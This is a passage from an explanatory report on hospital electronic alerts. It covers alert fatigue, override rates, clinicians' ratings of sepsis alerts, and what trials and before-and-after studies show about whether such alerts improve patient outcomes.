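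To look for desensitization, the researchers followed six new reminders from launch. Only acceptance of the flu vaccine reminder peaked early and then declined, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders is a small sample. The clinicians were also already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so they may have been desensitized to new ones from the start.

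Other evidence on desensitization is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* tracked responses to a warning about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode between 34% and 40% of the warnings each year from 2020 to 2024, with no upward trend. But together they received only about 470 warnings a year, so few would have seen the warning often enough to get used to it.

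Nurses may also keep responding to sepsis alerts that are usually false if they receive few of them. About four in five COMPOSER alerts were false, yet *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses' responses stayed consistent over five months. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month.

### What junior doctors describe

For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals. The doctors described missing some alerts, mostly those that didn't interrupt them. They recognized others by their color or title and dismissed them unread, which one doctor compared to "whack-a-mole". They also found alerts tiring when they were hard to interpret or act on.

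The doctors often didn't think of quick dismissal as fatigue, and some saw it as an efficient way to deal with familiar alerts. Quick dismissal is risky when two alerts look alike. One doctor said that allergy and drug interaction warnings often looked alike and took a little longer to tell apart.

Staff describe becoming desensitized to alerts as well as overloaded by them. One doctor paid attention again for a while after a mistake, then became complacent. Another said that any font or color stops working after it has appeared 20 times in a day. Ancker and colleagues' monthly averages would not show a change that happens within a day or a week.

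Colleagues also shape how doctors respond to alerts. New doctors watched others click through alerts and learned to see them as a nuisance. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could leave it to someone else. One doctor took a "not now" button to mean that the alert couldn't be very important. More experienced doctors reported less fatigue than when they were junior, because they could decide faster how to respond.

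Newton and colleagues caution that, as far as they know, their participants had used only knowledge-based alerts, which apply rules that people wrote, such as a list of drugs that shouldn't be combined. AI alerts might take more effort if their information is complex or keeps changing. They might also be right so often that busy doctors accept them without thinking. The second concern applies less to current sepsis alerts. At Tufts, one flagged patient in seven had sepsis, so a doctor who stopped thinking would be more likely to dismiss an alert than accept it.

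### What an override means

Override rates vary with the type of alert and the setting. The figures below come from Ancker and colleagues, the painkiller study and three other analyses of alert records. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* examined one institution's pop-ups from the first half of 2023. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) studied 139 alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a warning about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease.

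| Alert | Setting | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions and allergies | Primary care, New York | Over 99% |
| The 11 pop-ups with the most overrides | One institution, 2023 | About 95% |
| All other pop-ups | Same institution | 75% |
| 139 alerts of many kinds | Vanderbilt, 2019–2020 | 88% |
| Clinical reminders | Primary care, New York | About 80% |
| High blood pressure in kidney disease | Primary care | 60%, plus 15% postponed |
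| Painkillers and genes | All specialties | 37% |
| Painkillers and genes | Hospital inpatients | 14% |

A few alerts can account for much of the burden. One institution had 1,500 kinds of pop-up, and the 11 in the second row produced nearly half of all overrides.

An override can be appropriate. Clinicians overrode 742 of the 1,243 blood pressure alerts, and in 650 of those cases the reason they chose was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The records don't show whether they followed through. If Mrs. Keller's nurse dismisses an alert and goes straight to her bedside, the alert has served its purpose, but the software may record an override.

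Clinicians can also override an alert because of something they know about the patient. They overrode 60% of painkiller warnings for patients who had taken such a drug before, but only 4% for patients who hadn't. Most clinicians apparently judged that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* shows how overrides can usually be right and still do harm. Reviewers checked a medication system's alerts against patients' charts and found that only 7.3% were clinically appropriate. Physicians responded inappropriately to just 6% of all alerts, but nearly two-thirds of these errors, or about 4 in every 100 alerts, involved an appropriate alert. Physicians therefore mishandled roughly half of the appropriate alerts.

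*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an October 2026 review, recommends that, in addition to the override rate, managers track how many alerts each role receives, how quickly staff respond, why they override alerts and what happens to patients afterward.

Managers and clinicians also define a good alert differently. Khan and Schnipper interviewed clinicians and the people who run the alerts at a Boston hospital. A member of the information systems team called an alert "really good" if staff accepted it even 20% of the time. Safety leaders worried more about lacking an alert than about having too many. The team reviewed alerts that staff accepted 1% of the time or less, but retired at most two a month from a pool of thousands. The committees that had requested the alerts were often reluctant to retire them.

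### How staff rated a sepsis alert

The most detailed ratings of a live sepsis alert come from a teaching hospital in Philadelphia. Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed staff during six weeks in late 2016, five months after launch. The system sent 362 alerts about patients outside intensive care. The researchers asked a nurse and a provider (a physician or another clinician who can prescribe) to complete a survey within six hours of each alert. Nurses completed 180 surveys and providers completed 107.

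| Answer within six hours | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new after responding to the alert | 24% | 13% |
| Didn't change their view of the patient's sepsis risk | 55% | 62% |
| Said the alert changed the patient's management | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Ginestra and colleagues conclude that staff generally had a poor opinion of the system. The providers' answers suggest that many alerts came too late to tell them anything new, since 40% thought the patient had sepsis but only 9% changed anything. However, nurses and providers often rated different alerts, so their answers may differ partly because they were describing different patients.

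Nurses reported a change in care after 30% of the 180 alerts they rated, or 54 alerts. Even if nothing changed after the alerts they didn't rate, care changed after 54 of 362 alerts, or 15%. That is a reasonable rate for an alert that asks for a quick look at the patient, although a change in care doesn't necessarily help. The same calculation for providers gives about 3%.

In *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, an interim report on the same study, staff who found the alert helpful mentioned better communication within the team and more frequent monitoring. Those who didn't said it responded to irrelevant findings and to abnormalities they already knew about.

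Doctors in training made similar complaints in a January 2026 survey, *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. Only 18 of 80 found their hospital's sepsis alert helpful. Among the 67 who were unhappy with the alert or its accompanying treatment advice, 75% said the tools often flagged patients who clearly weren't septic, and 69% said septic patients already had the right orders. Half disliked getting the alert as they opened a chart, when they usually had another task in mind.

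Emergency doctors were much happier with pages that named a specific step in sepsis care, such as antibiotics, blood cultures or a lactate test. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* reports that doctors rated the pages helpful in 61 of 70 survey responses. One doctor said a page had alerted them that nobody had ordered blood cultures. The system sent 371 pages in 35 days, so most pages went unrated, and satisfied doctors may have been more likely to answer. But each senior doctor got fewer than one page per shift, and the team dropped its reminders about low blood pressure because a bedside alarm already covered it.

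Less experienced clinicians may value these alerts more. In *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, a survey with 114 responses, staff with up to five years of experience found a sepsis alert more useful than their senior colleagues did. This is compatible with Newton and colleagues' finding that junior doctors tire more easily, because an alert can teach a beginner something and still take effort to interpret.

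### What nurses do with too many alarms

Nurses are the first to receive many deterioration alerts and must decide which ones need a doctor's attention. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review of research for nurses, covers sensors that patients wear on the ward. Of the 48 studies in the review that examined alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Frequent false alarms interrupted nurses and added to their workload, and some staff came to ignore alarms, including ones that could have signaled deterioration. Some hospitals turned alarms off or avoided them because nurses had previously found them exhausting.

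Turning an alarm off removes the true alerts along with the false ones. A hospital that sets the threshold too low in order to catch every case could therefore end up catching none, if the false alerts lead staff to turn the alarm off. Wearable sensors make this more likely because they take readings far more often than the three a day in Mrs. Keller's record, and each reading can set off a false alarm.

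By contrast, nurses who used COMPOSER closed only about 6% of alerts without giving a response. Their most common response, over half of the total, was that they would notify the doctor immediately. The responses don't show whether nurses then made the call, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a high share of false alerts always leads people to ignore alerts.

With AI alerts, nurses also have to consider how uncertain the model is and who is accountable for the decision, according to the October 2026 review. A nurse who overrides an alert for a patient who later collapses may have to explain the override. That gives nurses a reason to pass alerts they don't believe to doctors, who then have to deal with them. Recording an override reason such as "examined at 2:20, abdomen soft, recheck at 3" would protect the nurse and help the next person know what to look for.

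### Fewer alerts, and the cases they would have caught

Hospitals can reduce the alert burden by showing only the alerts that a model predicts will be useful. Liu and colleagues describe their earlier filter for medication alerts, which was trained on past records to predict whether a clinician would accept each alert. In testing, it could have hidden 54% of the alerts, including 430 that clinicians had accepted (0.9% of accepted alerts). *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a review, describes a system that cut alerts from 1,613 to 158 a month. Its sensitivity was 81%, so it missed about one prescribing error in five.

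The 0.9% measures lost acceptances, not missed errors. If a tired doctor wrongly dismissed a warning, the filter learned to treat that warning as useless, and hiding it counted as a success. Where doctors mishandle half of the appropriate alerts, a filter trained on their responses will learn to hide some of the most important ones.

In the newer Vanderbilt study, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 2,991,823 alerts to predict whether clinicians would accept each one, then used explanation methods to turn the model's behavior into if-then rules. One resulting suggestion was to stop showing a warning about painkillers in pregnancy on the ward for mothers who had already given birth. The researchers kept only rules for situations where clinicians had rejected more than 98% of the alerts, which left 1,727 suggestions. They judged 96 of these helpful, because the hospital had already made the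 same or a similar change or because clinical staff agreed with them. Those 96 would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total.

Clinicians would lose few alerts that they would have accepted, about 5,600 over two years if up to 2% of the removed alerts were of that kind. The benefit is also narrow, because two alerts account for 92% of the reduction. One is about confirming that a patient had reached a bed, and the other is about incomplete medication lists.

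Staff review prevented some dangerous changes to the alerts. One suggestion was to stop showing a suicide-risk alert to a group of mental health staff who rarely accepted it. Clinicians rejected the suggestion because a staff member's department did not affect the patient's risk, and they proposed retraining the staff instead. A similar rule for sepsis could silence alerts on the ward where staff ignore them most. Explanations were useful here to the people who maintain the alerts, who had time to question each rule without a patient waiting.

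A hospital can also tailor alerts to individual patients. A clinician in Khan and Schnipper's study wanted to record that a patient's blood pressure is normally low, so that the sepsis alert would take it into account. Khan and Schnipper suggest that hospitals could also suppress alerts once someone has ordered cultures or a lactate test. An old exception could hide a new illness, so exceptions should expire after a day or two.

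Tiered delivery keeps pop-ups for the most urgent cases and shows other alerts less intrusively, so staff may overlook more of those other alerts. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded to interruptive alerts much more than to noninterruptive ones. At Tufts, 20 of 140 alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Suppose staff check the patient after 60% of pop-ups and 20% of passive icons. If every alert is a pop-up, they check 12 of the 20 septic patients. Now suppose the hospital keeps pop-ups for the 70 highest scores, which include 14 of the 20, and uses icons for the rest. At the same response rates, staff check an average of 9.6 septic patients, 8.4 from pop-ups and 1.2 from icons. Tiering would catch more patients only if staff responded to more than about 77% of the remaining pop-ups.

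Sending alerts to a dedicated team interrupts ward staff less and makes someone responsible for each alert, so nobody can assume that a colleague will deal with it. Suppose a remote nurse spends five minutes on the chart of each of the 140 patients and phones the ward about 50 of them, including 17 with sepsis. About a third of the calls then concern a patient with sepsis, compared with one in seven alerts. The reviews take nearly 12 hours of nursing time, and the ward gets no call about three patients with sepsis. The calls can also come late, as Sandhu found at Duke.

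### Whether reasons save time or use it up

An alert takes longer to read when it includes an explanation. The total reading time per shift is the time per alert multiplied by the number of alerts. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each. In *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*, a small study of sepsis alerts in intensive care, clinicians had a median of two alerts to acknowledge per shift. The other figures in the table, 40 pop-ups of all kinds per shift and 30 seconds to read an alert with its reasons, are invented.

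| | Alerts per shift | Seconds each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts without reasons | 2 | 5 | 10 seconds |
| Sepsis alerts with reasons | 2 | 30 | 1 minute |
| All pop-ups without reasons | 40 | 5 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| All pop-ups with reasons | 40 | 30 | 20 minutes |

A doctor can read the reasons for two sepsis alerts in almost no time. If every pop-up came with reasons, reading them all would take 20 minutes of the shift, and most doctors would stop reading them.

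Reading the list of inputs that raised a score saves time only if it lets clinicians skip enough checks, and the list rarely justifies skipping one. In the earlier example, the probability of sepsis was still about 8% even when the list was implausible, well above the 2% that makes a quick check worthwhile. Clinicians can skip the check when the list reveals a false reading. Suppose, as before, that false readings cause 5 of 140 alerts and that each needless check takes five minutes. Catching all five would save 25 minutes, but reading 140 lists at 30 seconds each would take 70 minutes. Reading the lists would save time only if each took less than 11 seconds.

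Information that staff would otherwise look up is a better use of their reading time. One doctor in the study by Newton and colleagues complained that finding one answer took six clicks, and some doctors felt worn out by missing alerts as well as by unnecessary ones. If a trend line takes ten seconds to read and saves 40 seconds of searching, it saves a net 30 seconds on every alert, true or false, or 70 minutes over 140 alerts. Mrs. Keller's doctor would save time if the alert showed her pulse readings since morning, the beta-blocker on hold and the tests already ordered. "Lactate +10, heart rate +6" would not help in this way, because the doctor would still have to open the chart.

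A longer alert takes more attention as well as more time. One of the Australian doctors was most likely to read an alert of about ten words. Another doctor, interrupted while keeping six things in mind, might lose two of them. Mrs. Keller's alert could therefore open with "Heart rate up from 82 to 108 since morning. Recheck," with everything else a click away. A repeat alert could be even shorter and show only what has changed since the last one. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that repeats made up more than half of the sepsis alerts in a children's intensive care unit.

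## Whether alerts improve care, from trials and before-and-after studies

In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients' clinicians receive an alert. The two groups of patients should otherwise be alike, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in outcomes to the alert. Hospitals more often turn an alert on for everyone and compare patients from before and after. This is cheaper, but something other than the alert could explain a difference.

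Most of these studies report a relative risk, which is the risk in the alert group divided by the risk in the comparison group. A value of 1 means no difference, and 0.8 means the risk was one-fifth lower in the alert group. A hazard ratio is interpreted in much the same way but also accounts for when events happened. The 95% confidence interval, shown in brackets, is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If it includes 1, the alert may have had no effect.

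### An alert that was nearly always right

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It causes no symptoms, and staff record fewer than half of cases. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert for the condition on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software applied a standard definition, a rise in creatinine in the blood, rather than making a prediction. Only 11 of the patients turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors.

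The alert was a pop-up that appeared whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant opened the patient's chart. It let them add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and linked to a menu of blood tests, urine tests and scans. It included no advice specific to the patient, such as which of their drugs might be damaging the kidneys. Clinicians could agree or disagree with the diagnosis, and either answer silenced the pop-up for that clinician for 48 hours. Typically, seven people opened a patient's chart and so could have seen the alert.

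The alert slightly changed what clinicians did. In the alert group, 38.4% of patients had an order for a fluid drip within a day, compared with 34.8% with usual care, and 70% had the diagnosis on record by discharge, compared with 63%. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, started dialysis or developed worse kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 0.93 to 1.13).

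At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with the alert died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without it (8.6%), a relative risk of 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06).

Chance could have produced some of this difference. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they split them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Adjusting for differences between patients lowered the relative risk to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31). But the death rate without the alert matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier, so it was not unusually low by chance.

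Wilson and colleagues found that extra fluids, drugs, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the pop-up and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. They suggest that the alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or pushed them to do something unnecessary, perhaps for fear of legal trouble. They treat the finding as a hypothesis to test, but it undermines the assumption that an alert can do no harm. The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because the risk seemed minimal.

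*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, which pooled the studies of such alerts, concludes that they are unlikely to cut deaths by even 10%. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so the alerts gave doctors little they could usefully do.

### Showing a risk or naming a drug

Two trials in the Yale New Haven health system tested different alerts for heart failure. The first, REVEAL-HF, included 3,124 hospitalized adults. For patients in the alert group, clinicians saw an algorithm's estimate of the patient's risk of dying within a year and decided for themselves how to respond. MDedge reports that the alert had no effect on clinical decisions or on any primary or secondary outcome.

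The trial's lead investigator, Tariq Ahmad, acknowledged that many clinicians may have paid little attention to the alert. According to AJMC, the researchers also thought the information might have helped some patients, but too few for the trial to detect a benefit. An investigator told Healio (2022) that without a recommendation attached to the risk, "clinicians do not know what to do with this information."

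In the second trial, *PROMPT-HF* (American College of Cardiology, 2022), the alert named the treatment. Researchers randomized 100 clinicians who treated outpatients with weakly pumping hearts, and half received a customized alert for each eligible patient. The alert showed the patient's clinical details, linked to the treatment guideline and stated that the patient was not taking all four recommended classes of drug.

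Within 30 days, 25.7% of patients in the alert group had a drug from another of these classes added, compared with 18.7% in the other group, or about one additional patient for every 14 whose clinician received alerts. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* gives the relative risk as 1.41 (1.03 to 1.93).

This contrast supports naming an action in the alert, but less strongly than it first appears. PROMPT-HF counted prescriptions of the drugs its alert recommended, while REVEAL-HF also measured patient outcomes. Outpatient doctors adjusting long-term treatment may also find it easier to follow a drug recommendation than hospital doctors treating an acute illness. I.M. Matters' *EHR alerts may help boost guideline-directed therapy for heart failure* (2022) notes that industry funded PROMPT-HF.

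A follow-up tested the setting directly. *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration* describes PROMPT-AHF, in which clinicians saw a personalized alert while entering orders for hospital patients with acute heart failure. It included 1,012 patients, and this time the alerts did not increase prescribing. *Digital solutions to optimize guideline-directed medical therapy prescription rates* also reports both a success and a failure for alerts of this kind. Alerts that name a drug can therefore increase prescribing, but they don't always do so.

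The kidney researchers also moved toward naming a specific action for clinicians to take. In a later trial with more than 5,000 patients, the alert appeared only for those who had kidney injury and were taking a drug that could worsen it. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that the alert led clinicians to stop significantly more of these drugs. Clinical outcomes improved in one subgroup.

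A score with no action attached did poorly again in MARS-ED, an emergency department trial in which treating physicians saw a machine-learning estimate of the patient's risk of dying within 31 days. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.84, at least as good as the doctors' own intuition. Treatment plans changed for one of the 644 patients whose doctors saw the score, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups. A high score may add little when a doctor has just examined the patient and already considers them very ill.

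### Two warnings that reduced deaths

Other trials found a benefit from alerts that named no treatment. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and sent the physician a report and a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99), so the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to almost none.

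The pattern within the trial makes a real effect more likely. The reduction in deaths was mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), and these patients also received more intensive care if their doctors got the alert. Deaths from heart causes in this group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, although the interval is very wide (0.01 to 0.56). The researchers don't know exactly how the alert led to fewer deaths. It may have found risks the doctors had not seen, which an estimate of prognosis in known heart failure rarely does.

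The largest trial tested CONCERN, the early warning system based on nurses' documentation. Rossetti and colleagues randomized 74 hospital units, half to show the system's risk icon and half to usual care, and analyzed 60,893 hospital stays. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The whole clinical team could see the icon, starting 24 hours after admission. Hospitals kept their existing rules about when to call for help, so a red icon didn't require anyone to act.

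| Outcome | CONCERN units | Usual care | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

According to NEJM Clinician, CONCERN prevented one death for every 250 patients. Death rates were low partly because the trial excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. Patients in CONCERN units also went home sooner, after an average of 157.9 hours compared with 172.7 in the other units. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ clearly between the two groups.

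The researchers followed each patient only to the first bad event, so they didn't count deaths that came after an unplanned transfer or sepsis. This could have hidden some deaths in the CONCERN units, which had about 40 fewer counted deaths but 18 more unplanned transfers for every 10,000 patients. Even if all 18 additional patients had later died, the units would still have had about 22 fewer deaths, assuming that the other transferred patients fared equally well in both groups. Sepsis was also less common in the CONCERN units, so the uncounted deaths probably don't explain the lower death rate.

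Staff knew which units had the icon. Patients also moved between units, so the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. These problems are common in trials of ward displays, and the mortality difference is large enough that they are unlikely to explain all of it. The icon probably had some benefit, but the size of that benefit is less certain, especially as both health systems were in the northeastern United States.

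### A similar display that made no difference

In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested a display similar to CONCERN at the University of Virginia. They randomized groups of beds on an 85-bed heart ward, covering 10,422 visits. For some beds, monitors showed how the patient's risk of several kinds of crisis was changing. The risk score was based on heart monitoring, vital signs and laboratory results and updated every 15 minutes.

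The trial's protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), describes a serious effort to get staff to use the score. Research coordinators joined ward rounds to discuss the trends, and nurses looked at the score when they took vital signs. If it rose by two or more points within three hours, the guideline suggested that the nurse assess the patient and consider telling a doctor, but staff did not have to respond. The team expected each nurse to see such a rise about once every three shifts, so alert fatigue was unlikely.

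The display did not change the main outcome, which was hours free of death, cardiac arrest, emergency surgery, emergency intubation or emergency transfer to intensive care. Among patients who had one of these events, those with the display had more event-free hours, but the difference could have been due to chance. The score did identify sicker patients. Those whose score spiked sharply stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days, twice as long as the others.

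In the trial reported by Keim-Malpass and colleagues, staff transferred 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display and tended to move sicker patients into those beds. The researchers removed transferred patients from the analysis at the time of transfer, which undid part of the randomization and weakened the trial. Although staff evidently thought the display was useful, the trial couldn't show that it was.

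Three differences might explain why CONCERN succeeded and this display didn't. CONCERN's trial was about six times larger. Its icon appeared on the patient list that doctors and nurses already used. It also gave doctors information they often lacked, that a nurse was worried, whereas staff on a heart ward already watch their patients' monitors closely.

The Virginia team had reason to hope that a display alone could work, because in an earlier trial of more than 3,000 very premature babies, showing a risk score based on heart rate cut deaths by 20%. Premature babies can develop sepsis before staff notice any signs, and doctors can respond quickly with tests and antibiotics. In *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, Spaeder, Lee and colleagues report that cardiac arrests fell slightly after a children's intensive care unit began using the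 same software, but the fall could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing patients before and after launch

Most reports of successful alerts come from hospitals that compared results before and after the alerts began. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) covers two ward areas at a British hospital where software began to relay abnormal vital signs directly to the rapid response team. Calls to the team rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%).

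*Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital in Saudi Arabia that replaced manual calls with automatic ones. Resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, began sending alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index straight to response teams. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality was 23.1% before the change and 18.6% after it.

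These results are encouraging, but something else that changed between the two periods, such as staffing, the mix of patients or a new sepsis protocol, could explain some or all of them. In *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) give this problem, called confounding by time, as a reason to doubt most studies of warning scores. In the British study, orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135 between the two periods, so care was changing in other ways too.

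An alert can also change which patients the hospital counts. Suppose doctors recognize 100 patients with sepsis before an alert launches, and 25 die. Afterward they recognize 100 similar patients, of whom 25 die, plus 30 milder cases they would have missed before, of whom two die. Mortality among patients with recognized sepsis falls from 25% to 21%, even though the alert prevented no deaths.

Studies of kidney alerts show that the choice of method matters. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* found that 30-day mortality fell from 36.7% to 30.5% after a hospital introduced an alert and a standard set of treatments. Wilson and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of 64,512 patients in which mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. They also cite a British study of 24,059 episodes in which hospitals switched on their alerts at different times in a random order, so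 that patients with and without the alert could be compared over the same period. It found shorter stays but no change in mortality.

Across the field, nonrandomized studies have also reported better results than randomized trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten earlier nonrandomized studies of kidney alerts found better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomized trials had less favorable results, and some found signs of harm. Part of the difference may be that alerts work better when combined with a set of treatments, but before-and-after studies are still likely to make an alert look better than a trial would.

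### Stronger comparisons without randomization

Some studies compare patients treated in the same period, which limits confounding by time. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York compared 2,740 patients in four units this way. According to Medical Economics (2024), nurses, physicians or a rapid response team received deterioration alerts in some units, while in others the software generated alerts but nobody received them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* presents the results as favorable. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and with only four units, one unusually good team could affect the result.

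In Kaiser Permanente's program, remote nurses review each alert before contacting the hospital's response team. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the program and at hospitals still waiting for it. Mortality within 30 days of reaching the threshold was lower at hospitals with the program. Because every hospital used the same threshold, the comparison was not skewed by clinicians recognizing more mild cases once alerts began.

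Gallo and colleagues evaluated Stanford's alert by comparing patients whose scores peaked just above and just below its threshold. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is much like one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only the second patient's nurse and physician receive the alert instructing them to meet and work through a checklist. This method, called regression discontinuity, looks for a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold. The study used patients within seven points of the threshold on either side, about 960 of the 9,938 admitted.

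Response-team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the alert threshold than just below it (0.8 to 20.1 points). The researchers found no such difference in patients from before the launch or from units without the alert. The result depended somewhat on which patients they counted, because the interval included zero when they added those more than nine points from the threshold. It also applies only to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest ones.

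The Stanford study found no sign of fewer deaths. Its estimate was 0.4 points lower, but the data were consistent with anything from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher. The study counted a transfer to intensive care as a bad outcome that the alert should prevent. In the CONCERN trial, more transfers came with fewer deaths, and the researchers argue that patients may have benefited partly because they were transferred early. A change in transfers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what happened to the patients afterward.

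### Quick and slow answers to a sepsis alert

The best-known evidence for an AI sepsis alert comes from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system whose users said in interviews that they didn't need to know its logic. Henry and colleagues describe a page in the patient's record that adapts to the user's role and the patient's condition, with one part for the nurse's assessment and others for the provider. The page prompts the provider to record whether the patient has sepsis, and the system then helps the team track urgent treatment steps.

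Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS sent 31,591 alerts, and staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. It attributes part of the difference to early work with nurses and intensive care doctors on TREWS, but lists training data, the definition of sepsis and institutional support as other possible causes.

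The study of patient outcomes followed 590,736 patients and analyzed the 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Physician's Weekly reports that patients whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours had lower mortality than the others, by 3.3 percentage points, or 18.7% in relative terms, which implies rates of about 14.3% and 17.6%. Patients with confirmed alerts also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a 4.5-point difference in mortality among patients whom the system marked as high risk, and notes that several authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS.

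Every patient in this study had an alert, and the groups differed in how quickly someone answered it, so there was no comparison group without one. Whatever made staff slow to respond may also have made patients more likely to die, a risk called confounding by responsiveness. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed team, whose patients might do worse with or without an alert.

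The invented figures below show how large this effect could be. Suppose the alert does nothing, but patients flagged on busy shifts are twice as likely to die and staff on those shifts answer half as many alerts in time.

| | Calm shifts | Busy shifts | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Answered within three hours | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Deaths among them | 80 | 80 | 160 (13.3%) |
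| Answered later | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 20 | 120 | 140 (17.5%) |

Answering alerts quickly appears to save more than four lives per 100 patients, although speed makes no difference on any given shift. The TREWS researchers adjusted for how sick patients were and how they presented, which removes some of the bias. They could not adjust for everything and describe the result as an association. Bias could also hide some of the benefit, if staff answered fastest for the patients who looked sickest.

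*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a nonrandomized 2026 study, found better outcomes where staff complied with more alerts. But compliance may be a sign of a well-run ward, which could have better outcomes for other reasons. To learn whether an alert's confirmation step saves lives, a hospital would have to randomize which alerts include it.

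*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert in Thailand. When staff had the alert, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Alerts can speed up treatment for sepsis. Faster treatment may save lives, but this result doesn't show how many.

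### Actions, recipients and reasons

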